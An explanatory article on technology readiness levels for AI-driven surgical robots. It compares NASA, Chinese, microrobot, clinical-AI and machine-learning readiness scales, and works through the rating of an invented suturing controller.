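# Technology readiness levels for AI-driven medical robots: from proof of concept to clinical use

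## Readiness, autonomy and the stages of testing

A technology readiness level (TRL) is a number, usually from 1 to 9, that indicates how far a technology has progressed from idea to routine use and in what settings it has been shown to work. NASA engineers devised the scale for spacecraft. Armed forces, research funders and companies have since applied it to many other technologies, including surgical robots.

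An AI-driven medical robot acts on a patient and depends on a machine-learned model for perception, planning or movement. Such a model learns its behaviour from examples or from trial and error, whereas older software follows rules that a programmer wrote. Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) describe a recent example in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*. Two robot arms, driven by a model trained on recordings of a surgeon's instruments, removed the appendix in three of four live rabbits while a surgeon told the system which phase of the operation to begin. A rating of such a system has to state how mature it is, how much of the work the robot does undirected, and where its makers tested it. Published claims often fail to distinguish these three things.

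### The nine levels

The scale grew out of the flight readiness review, the round of checks before a launch. Héder (2017), in *From NASA to EU*, traces this step to 1969, when planning for space stations led to a proposal for a similar review of technology that did not yet exist. Stan Sadin, a NASA researcher, conceived the first scale in 1974, according to NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels Demystified*. It had seven levels, which were not formally defined until 1989. The scale addressed a recurring problem in which research groups produced technology that flight programmes then failed to take up. NASA's managers found that handovers succeeded when the researchers had brought their work close to flight readiness.

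The 1989 scheme also set different thresholds for different parts. Electronic circuits could join a mission at level 5, after ground tests in simulated conditions, while propulsion had to reach at least level 6 and preferably 7. Héder did not find these separate thresholds in later uses outside space. They would be useful in medicine, because an arm that holds a camera and an arm that drives a needle are unlikely to need the same threshold.

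John Mankins, also of NASA, added two levels at the top in the late 1980s, and his white paper, *Technology Readiness Levels* (1995), gave all nine the wording that most later versions follow. In plain terms, and with "operational environment" where Mankins wrote of space, they are:

1. Researchers have observed and reported the basic principles.
2. Someone has worked out a practical use for them, still without experimental proof.
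3. Analysis and laboratory experiments show that the critical function can work (proof of concept).
4. The basic parts work together in a laboratory, in a rough assembly that engineers call a breadboard.
5. The parts work together in a relevant environment, with reasonably realistic equipment around them.
6. A representative prototype works in a relevant environment.
7. A prototype at or near full scale works in the operational environment.
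8. The finished system passes the tests that qualify it for use.
9. The finished system has proved itself in actual operation.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) made the technology readiness scale an international standard, ISO 16290, and confirmed it again in June 2024. ISO's *Space systems* (2013) defines three environments. A laboratory environment is controlled and sufficient to demonstrate the underlying principle. The operational environment is the full set of natural and induced conditions under which the technology must work. The relevant environment is the smallest part of the operational environment that is sufficient to demonstrate the critical functions. Whether a test environment is relevant therefore depends on the function being tested. If that function is passing a needle through wet, moving bowel, a dry plastic tube under good light is probably only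 a laboratory environment.

The defence sector adopted the scale after 1999, when Congress's auditor, the US General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office, or GAO), linked delays and overspending in weapons programmes to immature technology. It recommended that the Department of Defense acquire nothing below level 7. The European Space Agency followed in the mid-2000s. The European Union then included the levels in its research funding programme, Horizon 2020, although the health chapter of the 2014–15 work programme did not use them. GAO's *Appendix VIII* notes that organisations often tailor the definitions to their own products. There are also versions for medicine and for machine learning.

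The steps between levels are not equal, so reaching level 6 of 9 does not mean a robot is two-thirds of the way to clinical use. ISO warns that a level does not indicate the effort or cost of reaching the next one. Héder cites a chief scientist at Boeing who found in 2008 that most of the company's projects reached level 6 with less than a tenth of their total funds committed.

A readiness level also applies to one thing at one time. In an invented example, a teleoperated robot, whose arms copy the movements of a surgeon's hands at a console, is already on the market. Its maker adds a learned controller, a model that turns camera images and sensor readings into robot movements, to sew the bowel back together after the surgeon has removed a diseased section. The surgeon marks where the stitches should go, starts the controller, watches every stitch, and can stop it at any moment and finish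 by hand (a takeover). Each join needs 20 stitches. All numbers in this example are invented.

The robot in the example is at level 9, but that rating does not extend to the suturing controller. Mankins dealt with the same situation in rocketry, where a new engine for a launch vehicle already in service starts over at whatever level is appropriate to it. NASA is stricter and puts the idea for a major improvement to a proven fuel cell back at level 1, while the original cell stays at 9. Mankins's rule suits the suturing controller better, because its developers may well start with a proof of concept. Under either rule, the maker has two levels to report, and the lower one applies to the new function.

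### What a learned controller changes

The readiness scale covered software from the start. Mankins illustrated level 4 with a flight-control algorithm running on a laboratory bench with simulated inputs, and level 8 with a new control algorithm loaded into the Hubble Space Telescope's computer in orbit. The second case is similar to adding a controller to a robot that hospitals already own. However, ISO wrote its standard primarily for hardware and assumes that the element being assessed is a physical part of a system.

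*Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022), written for a group from the US Space Force, NASA and the National Reconnaissance Office, explains why that assumption causes problems. Engineers can track the size, weight and power consumption of an ordinary part as it matures. But the value of an autonomous system lies in its decisions, which depend on the data it receives and must be right in a range of circumstances that nobody can fully list in advance.

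The rabbit system of Yee and colleagues included a model meant to recognise the phase of the operation from video. The model failed with the endoscope (the camera inside the abdomen) that the team used for the robotic operations, so the surgeon had to select each phase by hand. Because a learned component depends on its data, changing the camera may lower it several readiness levels without any visible fault. A rating of the hypothetical suturing controller would therefore have to name the camera, the needle and the version of the model.

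Patients also vary, whereas spacecraft environments mostly do not. Héder calls space an essentially unchanging operational environment and computing the opposite. He gives the example of SHA-1, a cryptographic function that was secure when it appeared but that an attacker could defeat by 2015 with roughly $100,000 of rented computing, although the function itself had not changed. Héder concludes that a readiness level for information technology means little unless it specifies an environment and a date. Surgery falls between space and computing, and is probably nearer to computing for learned systems, because one patient's bowel may be thin and clean while the next patient's is swollen or stuck to neighbouring organs by scars from an earlier operation. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* (Shahid, Fatima and colleagues, 2026), a review of 220 studies,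 names the failure of simulator-trained controllers to capture anatomical variation as the main barrier to clinical use.

Older readiness scales assume that a human is in control and exercising judgement, whereas autonomy gives part of that authority to the machine. Hobbs and colleagues therefore treat trust as a second dimension of readiness. The research they review suggests that people tend to assume at first that automation is perfect, then lose confidence quickly after an error. Both states would do harm in surgery, because a surgeon who trusts the suturing controller too much takes over late, and one who trusts it too little interrupts good stitches or leaves the function switched off. A team therefore has to move the controller, the person supervising it and that person's means of intervening up the readiness scale together.

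### Levels of autonomy

Cars had a standard scale of automation before medical robots had anything similar. Yang, Cambias and colleagues (2017), in *Medical robotics*, proposed a six-level scale for these robots, and Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, adapted it to surgery. The two scales use the same names for most levels, but some of the boundaries between levels differ.

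| Level | Yang and colleagues | Lee and colleagues | Surgical example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no autonomy | The robot follows the user's commands | No robot takes part | Teleoperated surgery (Yang); surgery with hand-held instruments (Lee) |
| 1, robot assistance | The robot guides or assists; the person keeps continuous control | The surgeon directly controls every movement; the robot may steady or restrain the hand | A virtual boundary that keeps an instrument out of a forbidden zone |
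| 2, task autonomy | The robot performs a task that a person starts and monitors | The robot runs preprogrammed actions for one task, with information from the surgeon | A running suture where the surgeon has indicated; a water jet that removes prostate tissue to the surgeon's plan |
| 3, conditional autonomy | The robot generates strategies; a person selects or approves one | The robot proposes plans for the individual patient and carries out the approved one | Milling bone for a knee or hip implant |
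| 4, high autonomy | The robot makes medical decisions under a doctor's supervision | The robot selects the best plan and, once the surgeon approves, can finish without help | A "robotic resident" under a senior surgeon (hypothetical) |
| 5, full autonomy | The robot needs no human | The robot plans and performs the whole procedure without prior approval | A robot surgeon (hypothetical) |

The scales differ at their lowest levels. Yang and colleagues place the da Vinci, Intuitive Surgical's widely used teleoperated robot, at level 0, while Lee and colleagues place it at level 1. A quoted level is therefore ambiguous unless the writer says whose scale it comes from.

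At the higher levels, the disagreement is about what makes a robot autonomous. Lee and colleagues put a bone-milling robot at level 3 and found no robots cleared in the United States at levels 4 or 5. *Surgery 4.0*, a 2026 article on the operating room, puts robotic bone milling and laser eye surgery at level 4 because the machine cuts the tissue in a programmed sequence under supervision. Lee and colleagues give more weight to who chooses the plan, and in bone milling the surgeon still approves it. Their approach is more useful for rating autonomy, since a machine can execute a fixed sequence very well without making any decisions.

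One way round the dispute is to consider the separate functions that make up autonomy before assigning a single level. Nagy and Haidegger (2022), in *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation*, describe a technical report of the International Electrotechnical Commission, IEC/TR 60601-4-1, that splits autonomy into four functions: generating an option, selecting one, executing it and monitoring the result. In the invented example, the surgeon generates and selects the line of stitches, the controller executes it, and the surgeon monitors. This is level 2 on the scale of Yang and colleagues, whose own example is suturing of this kind. It differs from level 1 in that the surgeon's control is discrete (start, stop, take over) rather than continuous. The example fits level 2 less well on the scale of Lee and colleagues, because they describe actions at that level as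 preprogrammed and predictable, whereas a learned controller works out its movements afresh from every image. If a later version also proposed where the stitches should go and left the surgeon to approve, it would move to level 3 on both scales.

### Two separate axes

Hobbs and colleagues distinguish autonomy levels, which describe how roles are divided between person and machine, from readiness levels, which describe technical maturity. A robot can rank high on one scale and low on the other. Yee and colleagues cite a figure of about 3.15 million procedures performed with the da Vinci in 2025, so its readiness is not in doubt, but it has no autonomy on the scale of Yang and colleagues. Some controllers, by contrast, complete surgical tasks by themselves, but only in a simulator or on a bench. Shahid and colleagues focused on reinforcement learning, in which a controller improves by trial,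 error and reward. They found mostly simulation studies and no report of such a controller operating autonomously in a living person.

A test on a live animal does not imply autonomy either. In July 2026 a US team used a humanoid robot to remove the gallbladders of two live pigs, and headlines presented it as a robot performing surgery. But people teleoperated the robot throughout, as Li (2026) reported in *US research team uses Unitree G1 humanoid robot to perform surgery*. The rabbit study took place in the same kind of setting, but the robot's controller did much more of the work.

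Evidence of one system's readiness may not apply to another, even when both perform the same task at the same level of autonomy. Before the rabbit study, a research robot called STAR had already performed anastomosis, the joining of two hollow ends, in living animals. According to Yee and colleagues, STAR relied on engineered planners and markers. A learned controller for the same task is a different technology, so STAR's readiness level does not apply to it.

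Reviewers can score readiness and autonomy side by side. In *Machine Learning for Human-Autonomy Teaming in Surgical Skill Assessment*, Barati, Ramirez Campos and Doyle (2026) rated 92 studies of software that judges surgeons' skill. They placed 77.2% at readiness level 3 and 96.7% at autonomy level 0, which they defined for this review as no autonomous function. Most of this software is immature, but even a fully mature version could remain at autonomy level 0, because judging a surgeon's skill does not require moving an instrument.

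Neither number measures risk, which Lee and colleagues point out depends in the end on the procedure. Their list includes a hair-transplant robot at level 3, one level above the invented bowel controller, even though a leaking bowel join can kill a patient and a badly harvested hair follicle is only a nuisance.

### From simulation to the patient

Developers usually speak of six test settings, in rough order of realism. Each adds something that the one before it lacks.

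In silico testing, or simulation, runs entirely on a computer. Unlike a set of stored recordings, a simulation responds to the controller. When the controller moves, the simulated tissue shifts, and the next decision starts from the altered scene. A phantom is an artificial model of a body part, made for instance of silicone. Testing on one adds physical contact, and with it friction, slack in the instruments and delay. Yee and colleagues measured a pure delay of 85 milliseconds between a command and the response of their robot arm, followed by a further gradual lag. Such delays matter a good deal when a needle tip is already in tissue.

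Ex vivo testing adds real tissue or organs, removed from the body, which stretch, tear and differ from one specimen to the next. A human or animal cadaver adds the whole anatomy, so the robot must reach the bowel through the abdominal wall and work around neighbouring organs. In a live animal (in vivo), the tissue also bleeds, moves with each breath, and afterwards heals or fails to heal. A patient adds human disease and a medical history, such as inflamed tissue, earlier operations or drugs that slow healing.

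In practice, an experiment labelled as one of these settings can combine several. For the recordings that Yee and colleagues label ex vivo, the team opened rabbit cadavers, exposed the appendix and placed it inside a laparoscopic training phantom, thus using three of the settings at once. A rater therefore learns more from a description of the set-up than from its label.

Teams also do not always pass through the settings in order. This team began with the cadaver recordings and built a simulator from depth images of the same scene. It compared 31 candidate designs in the simulator and ran only the best one on the real arms. It then recorded a surgeon operating on four live rabbits, retrained the controller from scratch on 849 of those demonstrations, and let it operate on four other animals with the electrosurgical cutter armed. Training first on the cadaver recordings did not change any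 decision the controller made in the live animals, so the earlier settings were useful for choosing a design but not for training the controller to work in living tissue.

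## Choosing a readiness scale

Suppose the suturing controller joins the bowel in eight live pigs under a surgeon's supervision, and every join heals. Its makers could honestly report anything from level 4 to level 7, because several groups have rewritten NASA's nine levels for medicine or machine learning, and they put animal studies at different levels. A team therefore has to pick a scale before stating a level, and the right choice depends on who will use the number.

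### The Chinese standard for medical robots

The Beijing Intelligent Robot Industry Technology Innovation Alliance's *Assessment of technology readiness levels for medical robots* (2025) covers medical robots of every kind. It is a group standard (T/BTIAIRI 0002-2025), issued by an industry association for voluntary use, and took effect on 25 December 2025. Its drafters came from a centre of the industry ministry, universities, two major hospitals, the national institute that tests drugs and devices, and four robot makers. China's national research programme already used readiness levels to approve, manage and sign off projects. The standard ties the levels to the stages a medical device goes through before registration.

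| Level | Phase | Conditions | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Concept | A basic principle, a first market and feasibility study, a defined product and user | Literature review, market report |
| 2 | Design | Main functions, a list of required and desired features, a technical plan that experts have approved | Technical plan, feasibility report |
| 3 | Design | Theory or simulation shows that the key parts and the whole system are feasible; the team has identified risks and ways to control them | Feasibility test report, first risk report |
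| 4 | Principle prototype | The key modules exist and work in the laboratory; the design history is clear | Test reports and design files for key parts |
| 5 | Principle prototype | The modules work together in the laboratory; the team has set performance figures and assessed the risks | The prototype, function and safety reports |
| 6 | Test prototype | An improved, integrated prototype is safe and effective in simulated use; the team has fixed technical requirements and test methods | The prototype, whole-system report, technical requirements |
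| 7 | Test prototype | The prototype passes its performance tests and is safe and effective in live animals or human cadavers | Performance report, study protocol and study report |
| 8 | Product prototype | The device passes type testing, the clinical evaluation is complete, and the regulator has accepted the registration application for review | Type-test report, clinical evaluation report, notice of acceptance |
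| 9 | Product | The production line passes its quality audit; the product has its certificate and is on sale and in use | Certificate, production licence, post-market report |

A principle prototype only has to show that the idea works, and it can take any form. A test prototype is a complete system built with the final form in mind. A product prototype has every function of the product and is made by a production process whose key steps the maker has confirmed. Type testing, at level 8, checks the product prototype against its technical requirements. The invented controller is hard to place in this scheme because it runs on a robot already in production but may itself be only a principle prototype.

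The test setting also changes from level to level. Level 6 tests take place in an environment that reproduces the key conditions of use. The drafters reserve real use for level 8. They count tests on live animals and cadavers as close to real use, because the testers still control some of the conditions.

A robot must meet every condition of a level to be rated at that level, so the tests in eight pigs would not be enough to place the controller at level 7. Its makers would also need a written study protocol and a report showing that the prototype had met its performance targets. An academic team that went straight from a working prototype to animal tests, without these documents, could run an excellent pig study and still not qualify for level 7.

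Level 7 accepts tests in either animals or cadavers, which is a weakness for surgery. A join made in a cadaver cannot show whether it would leak a week later, yet the test earns the same level as one in pigs. Robots that cannot be tested on animals, such as exoskeletons that help patients walk, can instead reach level 7 through a small test in people.

Level 8 does not always involve a new clinical trial either. A maker may complete the clinical evaluation by comparing the device with a similar one, and some products need no clinical evaluation. None of the nine sets of conditions covers training data, model versions or changes in performance over time. Under the standard, a robot could therefore reach level 9 even if its learned component had never been tested on images from a second hospital.

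### The microrobot scale

*How microrobots should be translated* (Ceylan, Sinibaldi and colleagues, 2026) provides a scale for robots that move through the body without a cable or shaft, usually steered by magnets outside it. The robots range in size from about a centimetre down to a thousandth of a millimetre. The scale rates the whole system, including the magnets, the imaging and the means of removing the robot.

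Level 1 of the Chinese standard begins with a principle, whereas level 1 here is an unmet clinical need that doctors have helped to define. Ceylan and colleagues track two things together from that point on: whether the technology works in increasingly realistic settings, and whether it would do a patient any good. They group the nine levels under four milestones:

- **Milestone A, levels 1 to 4: feasibility.** The team defines the need (1), plans the whole system (2), shows that it works on a bench or in a simple phantom (3), and then tests it in realistic phantoms, removed tissue and small animals (4).
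- **Milestone B, level 5: clinical value.** Studies in large animals with the relevant disease show a meaningful improvement. The design is now locked.
- **Milestone C, levels 6 to 8: trials in people.** A first-in-human study (6) leads to a trial in a moderate number of patients (7) and a large trial at several centres (8).
- **Milestone D, level 9: clinical adoption.** The robot has approval, a way for hospitals to be paid for using it, and evidence from routine practice.

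Each level ends in a go/no-go decision, and a system that fails goes back for redesign or more tests. The earlier version, *Translating Milli/Microrobots with A Value-Centered Readiness Framework* (2025), had the same nine levels and two dimensions but described its thresholds more loosely, as success criteria.

Reaching level 5 takes much more than an animal study. The eight pigs in the invented example had healthy bowels, and nobody compared their joins with a surgeon's, so the controller would stay at level 4 on this scale. The rabbit appendix operations described earlier would probably also stay at level 4. Ceylan and colleagues call the move to level 5 the most significant leap and note that most researchers in their field never work beyond level 4, partly because a single robotics laboratory rarely has the required animal housing, surgical support and imaging. They also report that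 nobody had yet shown human data from such a robot, so the upper levels are a plan that no team has tried.

They justify a separate scale for microrobots by how these robots are built. A microrobot's shape, material, magnetism and visibility on a scan all depend on one another, so a small change can force a full redesign. They contrast this with catheters and large surgical robots, whose makers can swap parts late in development. Late swaps are feasible for a surgical robot's arms and instruments, but much less so for a learned controller, which can fail when someone changes the camera. Locking the design before the decisive animal study is therefore a good rule for the suturing controller too, even though the criteria for magnetic steering and retrieval do not apply to it.

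### Scales for judging published studies

Reviewers and editors need a scale they can apply from a paper alone. Van der Schot, Sikkel and colleagues (2022) adapted one in *Computer‐assisted fetal laser surgery in the treatment of twin‐to‐twin transfusion syndrome* for 30 studies of software that helps surgeons find and seal the blood vessels through which twins in the womb share blood unevenly. Tests on removed tissue or less realistic data count as level 3 or 4. Level 5 covers signs that a method would suit the operating room, such as tests on images from real fetal surgery. A working system validated in a preclinical study is at level 6, and one validated in a clinical study is at level 7. At level 8, a company has built the method into a commercial design, and at level 9, the product is on sale.

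These levels describe software whose output a surgeon views, so they are easier to reach than they would be for a robot. The reviewers gave level 6 to programs that outlined the placenta on scans because the scans came from living patients, although none of the programs had moved an instrument. A robot maker using the same scale could claim level 6 for a vision model tested on recordings.

The *IEEE Journal of Translational Engineering in Health and Medicine* asks authors to state the technology readiness level of their work. *The Need for Demonstrated Clinical Translational Evidence in Submissions*, by the journal's editors (Boyle, Forner-Cordero and colleagues, 2026), groups the nine levels into five bands. Levels 1–2 cover concepts, and levels 3–4 cover laboratory prototypes, including tests on healthy volunteers. Levels 5–6 cover preclinical work and early feasibility studies in patients.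 Levels 7–8 cover full-scale clinical trials, regulatory submissions and integration into clinical work. Level 9 is widespread use with long-term outcome data.

The journal accepts work from level 5 upwards, but its editors consider papers without pilot deployments or clinical trials out of scope, so a pig study can meet the level requirement and still be ineligible. The editors also grade evidence as low, moderate or high, and give priority to moderate and high evidence. Moderate evidence requires at least a limited group of patients.

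One of the editors' example submissions closely resembles the invented controller. It describes a force-feedback module added to a robot already on the market. In a test with 50 patients at two heart centres, the module cut tissue-handling errors by 30%. For papers on AI, the editors also expect training data that represent the intended patients, validation on outside data and a plan for monitoring the model in use. They welcome reports of systems that worked in the laboratory but failed in the clinic, an outcome that few scales accommodate.

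Reviewers of medical AI most often use a scale from intensive care. In *Machine learning in intensive care medicine* (Fleuren, Thoral and colleagues, 2020), three intensive-care doctors and a machine-learning researcher translated NASA's definition of each level. The first two levels are a clinical problem and a proposed solution. Levels 3 and 4, which the panel merged after trying the scale on 20 papers, cover building a model and testing it on the data at hand. At level 5, the model works on data from a different group of patients. At level 6, it runs live in a hospital with its output hidden from staff. At level 7, staff see the output, and researchers check safety and usability. Level 8 requires a comparison of patient outcomes, ideally in a randomised trial, and level 9 requires long-term evaluation in routine care.

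Of the 172 papers the panel scored, 93% were at level 4 or below. *Operationalization of Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Intensive Care Unit* (Berkhout, van Wijngaarden and colleagues, 2025) applied the same scale to 1,263 newer studies and found 74% at level 4 or below, 24% at level 5, 2% at levels 6 to 8 and none at level 9. The improvement came almost entirely from more teams testing their models on outside data. Forty of the newer studies used reinforcement learning, and none of those had brought a model into clinical use.

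Similar research can get very different ratings on different scales. *Artificial Intelligence in NICU and PICU* (2022), an article on intensive care for newborns and children, used general level definitions and rated most published systems at level 7, as prototypes tested in an operational environment. It also reported that few or none had run in a real intensive care unit. Research on children may have been somewhat more advanced, but a gap between level 4 and level 7 more likely comes from the definitions. A rater has to judge what counts as an "operational environment" but can check in the paper whether "staff see the results".

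### The machine-learning scale

*Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2021) presents a scale that measures how well a team has built and checked its data, code and model. The scale has ten levels, numbered 0 to 9. Level 0 is an idea that may not need data yet. Level 1 uses a small or synthetic sample, and level 2 uses simulated conditions close to the real ones. At level 3, the team turns its experimental code into a sound prototype. Level 4 is the first that requires real data representative of the intended use.

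At level 5, researchers hand the work to a product team, and many projects stall at this step. At level 6, the team writes code fit for users and tests the model on data that differ from its training data. At level 7, it connects the model to the existing system and checks each new version against a fixed reference dataset. At level 8, the team runs the model in shadow mode before release, so the model processes live data but nothing acts on its output. Level 9 is deployment, with constant checks for drift, which is gradual change in the incoming data that can make a model worse without any visible fault.

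Every level ends in a gated review, and the project cannot advance until the panel approves it or the team completes the tasks the panel sets. A supervisor alone can review level 0. Fellow researchers join the panel at level 1 and software engineers at level 3, and by level 8 it represents everyone with a stake in the product. The level 6 review must also cover regulatory compliance.

The team records the result on a readiness card, a short document that lists the owner, version, data sources, intended use, assumptions and known weak points. Lavin and colleagues show a card for a model that sorts images of brain tissue, then at level 4. According to the card, training images and later images must come from exactly the same sensor, and a new image source means retraining the full model. In the rabbit study, a card like this would have provided a set place to record that the phase-recognition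 model depended on the endoscope.

Two further rules suit a controller on an existing robot. First, a system's level is that of its least mature part, so a level 9 robot with a level 3 controller is a level 3 system. Second, projects can move down the scale. Any change to a deployed component sends it back to level 7 or earlier, and the team must pass the reviews again. Lavin and colleagues call such moves switchbacks and regard them as a normal part of development. They also expect a gap between simulation and the real world nearly every time, and require explicit tests of the transfer.

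Their method for ranking risks needs more care when applied to surgery. For each requirement, the team multiplies the probability of failure by a value from 1 to 10. Suppose, with invented figures, that the controller has a 1% chance of tearing the bowel (value 10) and a 5% chance of pausing for no reason (value 3). The tear scores 0.10 and the pause 0.15. The pause ranks higher, even though the tear could kill the patient, because a scale that stops at 10 cannot represent how much worse the tear is.

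The levels include no animal or patient stage. A team could do everything up to level 3 without touching tissue, and a successful operation on a pig does not by itself raise the software's level.

### The same evidence on six scales

The table follows the suturing controller from simulation to sale. The levels shown apply only if the team has also met each scale's other conditions for them. Fleuren and colleagues and Lavin and colleagues did not design their scales for robots, so the columns for those scales show the closest matching level.

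| Evidence | Chinese standard | Ceylan and colleagues | van der Schot and colleagues | IEEE journal | Fleuren and colleagues | Lavin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works in simulation only | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3–4 | 3–4 | 2 |
| Sutures removed bowel in a mock operating room | 6 | 4 | 3–4 | 3–4 | 3–4 | No set level |
| Succeeds in live pigs | 7 | 5 with disease and a proven benefit, otherwise 4 | 6 | 5–6 | 3–4 (no animal stage) | No set level |
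| Succeeds in a first-in-human study | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5–6 | 7 | No set level |
| Succeeds in a large controlled trial | 7, then 8 once the regulator accepts the application | 8 | 7 | 7–8 | 8 | No set level |
| On sale | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 once use is widespread | 9 once long-term results are in | 9 if monitored |

The step from pigs to patients carries the most risk, but it doesn't change the rating under the Chinese standard or the IEEE grouping. In the Chinese standard, the controller stays at level 7 until the maker has completed the type test, the clinical evaluation and the application. In the IEEE grouping, the animal study and the first patients fall in the same band. A reader who sees only "level 7" or "level 5–6" therefore can't tell whether the robot has operated on a person.

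All these scales except the last have nine levels to cover everything from an idea to routine use. They disagree partly because each group used more levels where its own readers needed detail. Ceylan and colleagues use three levels for trials in people, which puts large-animal tests at level 5. The Chinese drafters use one level for trials in people and more for prototypes, which puts animal tests at level 7. The higher number doesn't mean that the animal tests produced stronger evidence.

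The scales also measure different things. The fetal surgery scale and most of the IEEE grouping rank a device by how realistic its tests are, as NASA's original scale did. The top levels of the Chinese standard depend on regulatory paperwork. If a university hospital treated a hundred patients with the controller but never applied to sell it, the controller would stay at level 7, while a company could reach level 8 without a trial of its own if it had a similar device to compare against. Nobody can buy a robot without this paperwork, but it is weak evidence that patients do better. Berkhout and colleagues cite a review in which fewer than 2% of AI products authorised in the United States came with detailed scientific publications on safety and efficacy. A product without such publications would be at level 9 in the Chinese standard if it were a registered robot in use, but perhaps only at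 level 5 on the scale of Fleuren and colleagues.

The machine-learning and clinical-AI scales both follow data and software, but they can place the same test at different levels. For example, the controller might run silently during ordinary teleoperated surgery, computing the stitch it would make while the surgeon makes the real one. Fleuren and colleagues place this test at level 6, while Lavin and colleagues include it in level 8. The test is also weaker evidence for a robot than for a warning system, because the tissue responds to the surgeon's needle and the test can't show how the controller handles the results of its own movements.

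### Which scale for which purpose

A funder mainly has to decide whether to pay for the next stage. Ceylan and colleagues' scale suits this decision best because it requires a clinical need before any engineering and a benefit to patients before human trials, with a stopping rule at each level. A funder of larger robots would have to replace the criteria specific to microrobots. If a funding programme prescribes its own scale, applicants must use it, but they can still add Ceylan and colleagues' milestones to their plan.

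Lavin and colleagues' scale is the most useful for an engineering team because it covers the parts of a learned controller that can fail unnoticed. The team also needs a scale that covers testing on tissue, and the first seven levels of the Chinese standard do this well. The two ratings are best reported side by side, because an average would hide the weaker one.

The IEEE bands suit a journal because they are broad enough for authors to place their own work without much argument, and the editors' separate grades of evidence make up for some of the lost detail. The scale of Fleuren and colleagues is better for reviewing a whole field of medical AI, since its levels depend on facts that papers usually report.

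A manufacturer should use the Chinese standard, particularly for a product meant for China, because its evidence list is nearly a checklist for registration there. The documents needed at levels 8 and 9 differ in other markets, but the design files, technical requirements and test reports from earlier levels are still useful. The maker of a learned controller would still have to add the data and software checks that the standard lacks.

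A team has to report the name and version of its scale along with the level, because users alter scales. In *Machine Learning for Cardiovascular Outcomes From Wearable Data*, Naseri Jahfari, Tax and colleagues (2022) used the scale of Fleuren and colleagues but separated levels 3 and 4, which Fleuren's team had merged. They kept any study that used only public benchmark data at level 3, a rule that applied to 27 of their 55 studies. In *Mapping and Summarizing the Research on AI Systems*, Siira, Johansson and Nygren (2025) also separated the two levels, but by whether a team was still building a prototype or had optimised and validated its model on clinical data. Level 3 therefore has a different meaning in each review, although both cite the same source.

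A usable statement for the invented controller might read: "In March 2026, the robot with suturing controller version 2.1 was assessed at level 7 under T/BTIAIRI 0002-2025, based on results from eight live pigs with healthy bowel. The controller software was assessed at level 3 on the scale of Lavin and colleagues (2021). There are no patient data yet."

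## Assigning a level and checking it

NASA's *Technology Assessment/Insertion*, an appendix to the agency's systems engineering handbook, treats a readiness level as a record of a system's past performance. To assign a level, the rater establishes what a team has demonstrated and under what conditions, then finds the level whose definition matches.

GAO's *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* (2020) divides the work for large government purchases into five steps: plan the assessment and choose the team, identify the technologies that matter, rate them, write the report, and use it. With a learned component, the raters also have to pin down exactly what they are rating. A procedure for surgical robots might therefore run as follows:

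1. Fix the claim: task, patients, setting, autonomy level and software version.
2. Split the system into parts.
3. Rate each part from documents.
4. Take the lowest of these levels as the level of the whole.
5. Ask independent raters to repeat the rating.
6. Record what would raise the level.

### A worked rating

This example is set in June 2025, nine months before the statement at the end of the previous section. At that point, the suturing controller had not operated on a live animal. All the details are invented, and the levels follow Mankins's general wording.

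The claim reads: "Controller version 1.4 sews a line of 20 stitches, marked by the surgeon, in the small bowel of adults without inflammation or scarring, in an operating room, at autonomy level 2 on the scale of Yang and colleagues." It describes the intended job, which is usually harder than anything the team has tested so far. If the claim were only "sutures tissue", a run on a silicone tube would seem to support it.

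The raters also have to agree on their terms. NASA observes that everyone knows what a breadboard is but people define it differently. Here the raters define a laboratory environment as a still piece of bowel under even light. They define a relevant environment as fresh, wet bowel, seen through the robot's own camera, that moves as if the patient were breathing and has some blood in view.

For the second step, NASA works down a tree of systems, subsystems and components so that nobody overlooks a part. GAO concentrates on critical technologies, which are new or used in a new way and which the system needs to meet its performance requirements, budget and schedule. They can be hardware, software or processes. The takeover interface, which includes the pedal, display and software the surgeon uses to take control, qualifies as critical, although engineers may think of it as an accessory. The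 arm and the camera are old technologies, but they also qualify because they are now used with a learned controller.

| Part | Evidence so far (invented) | Level | Needed for the next level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm | Surgeons operate with it every day | 9 | Nothing |
| Camera | Surgeons operate with it every day | 9 | Nothing |
| Tissue-tracking model | Follows the cut edge of moving, bloody bowel through the robot's camera | 5 | Does the same as part of a representative prototype |
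| Learned controller | Sews still pieces of removed pig bowel on a bench | 4 | Sews moving, bloody bowel |
| Takeover interface | Engineers stop the robot and continue by hand on the bench | 4 | Surgeons do so with the needle in moving tissue |

The system is at level 4. The surgeon needs all of these parts during the same operation, so a proven arm is not enough if the method of stopping it is untested.

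To fill in such a table, NASA's raters ask what units the team has built, at what scale, and in what environment it tested them. Raters must still use some judgement, for instance to decide whether a test rig is close enough to the final design to count as a prototype. NASA advises comparing the two on form, fit and function. For a learned controller, the comparison should probably also cover the computer it runs on, since a slower computer delays every movement.

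Under the Chinese standard, the applicant must prove the level by writing a self-assessment that addresses each of its conditions and attaching the supporting documents. This is good practice for teams that use other scales too. A claim such as "the takeover function works reliably" then needs a test report to support it, and without one the rater cannot count the test.

The lowest-part rule gives an upper limit on the system's level. According to NASA, a unit whose parts have not yet been integrated has a lower level than any of those parts alone, and engineers have to judge how much lower. In the example, the team has run all five parts together on the bench, so the system stays at level 4. If the team had tested the tracking model only on stored video and the controller only with hand-drawn bowel edges, the system would be nearer to level 3.

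Lavin and colleagues describe this problem in an app that sorts household waste from phone pictures. Most of its components had already worked in other projects, but the team ran into many difficulties when combining them. A slight decline in the first vision model might go unnoticed for a long time because the user's input compensates for it, until an uncommon picture makes the whole app fail. A fault in a suturing robot could go unnoticed in the same way if the surgeon kept correcting the marked line without reporting the corrections.

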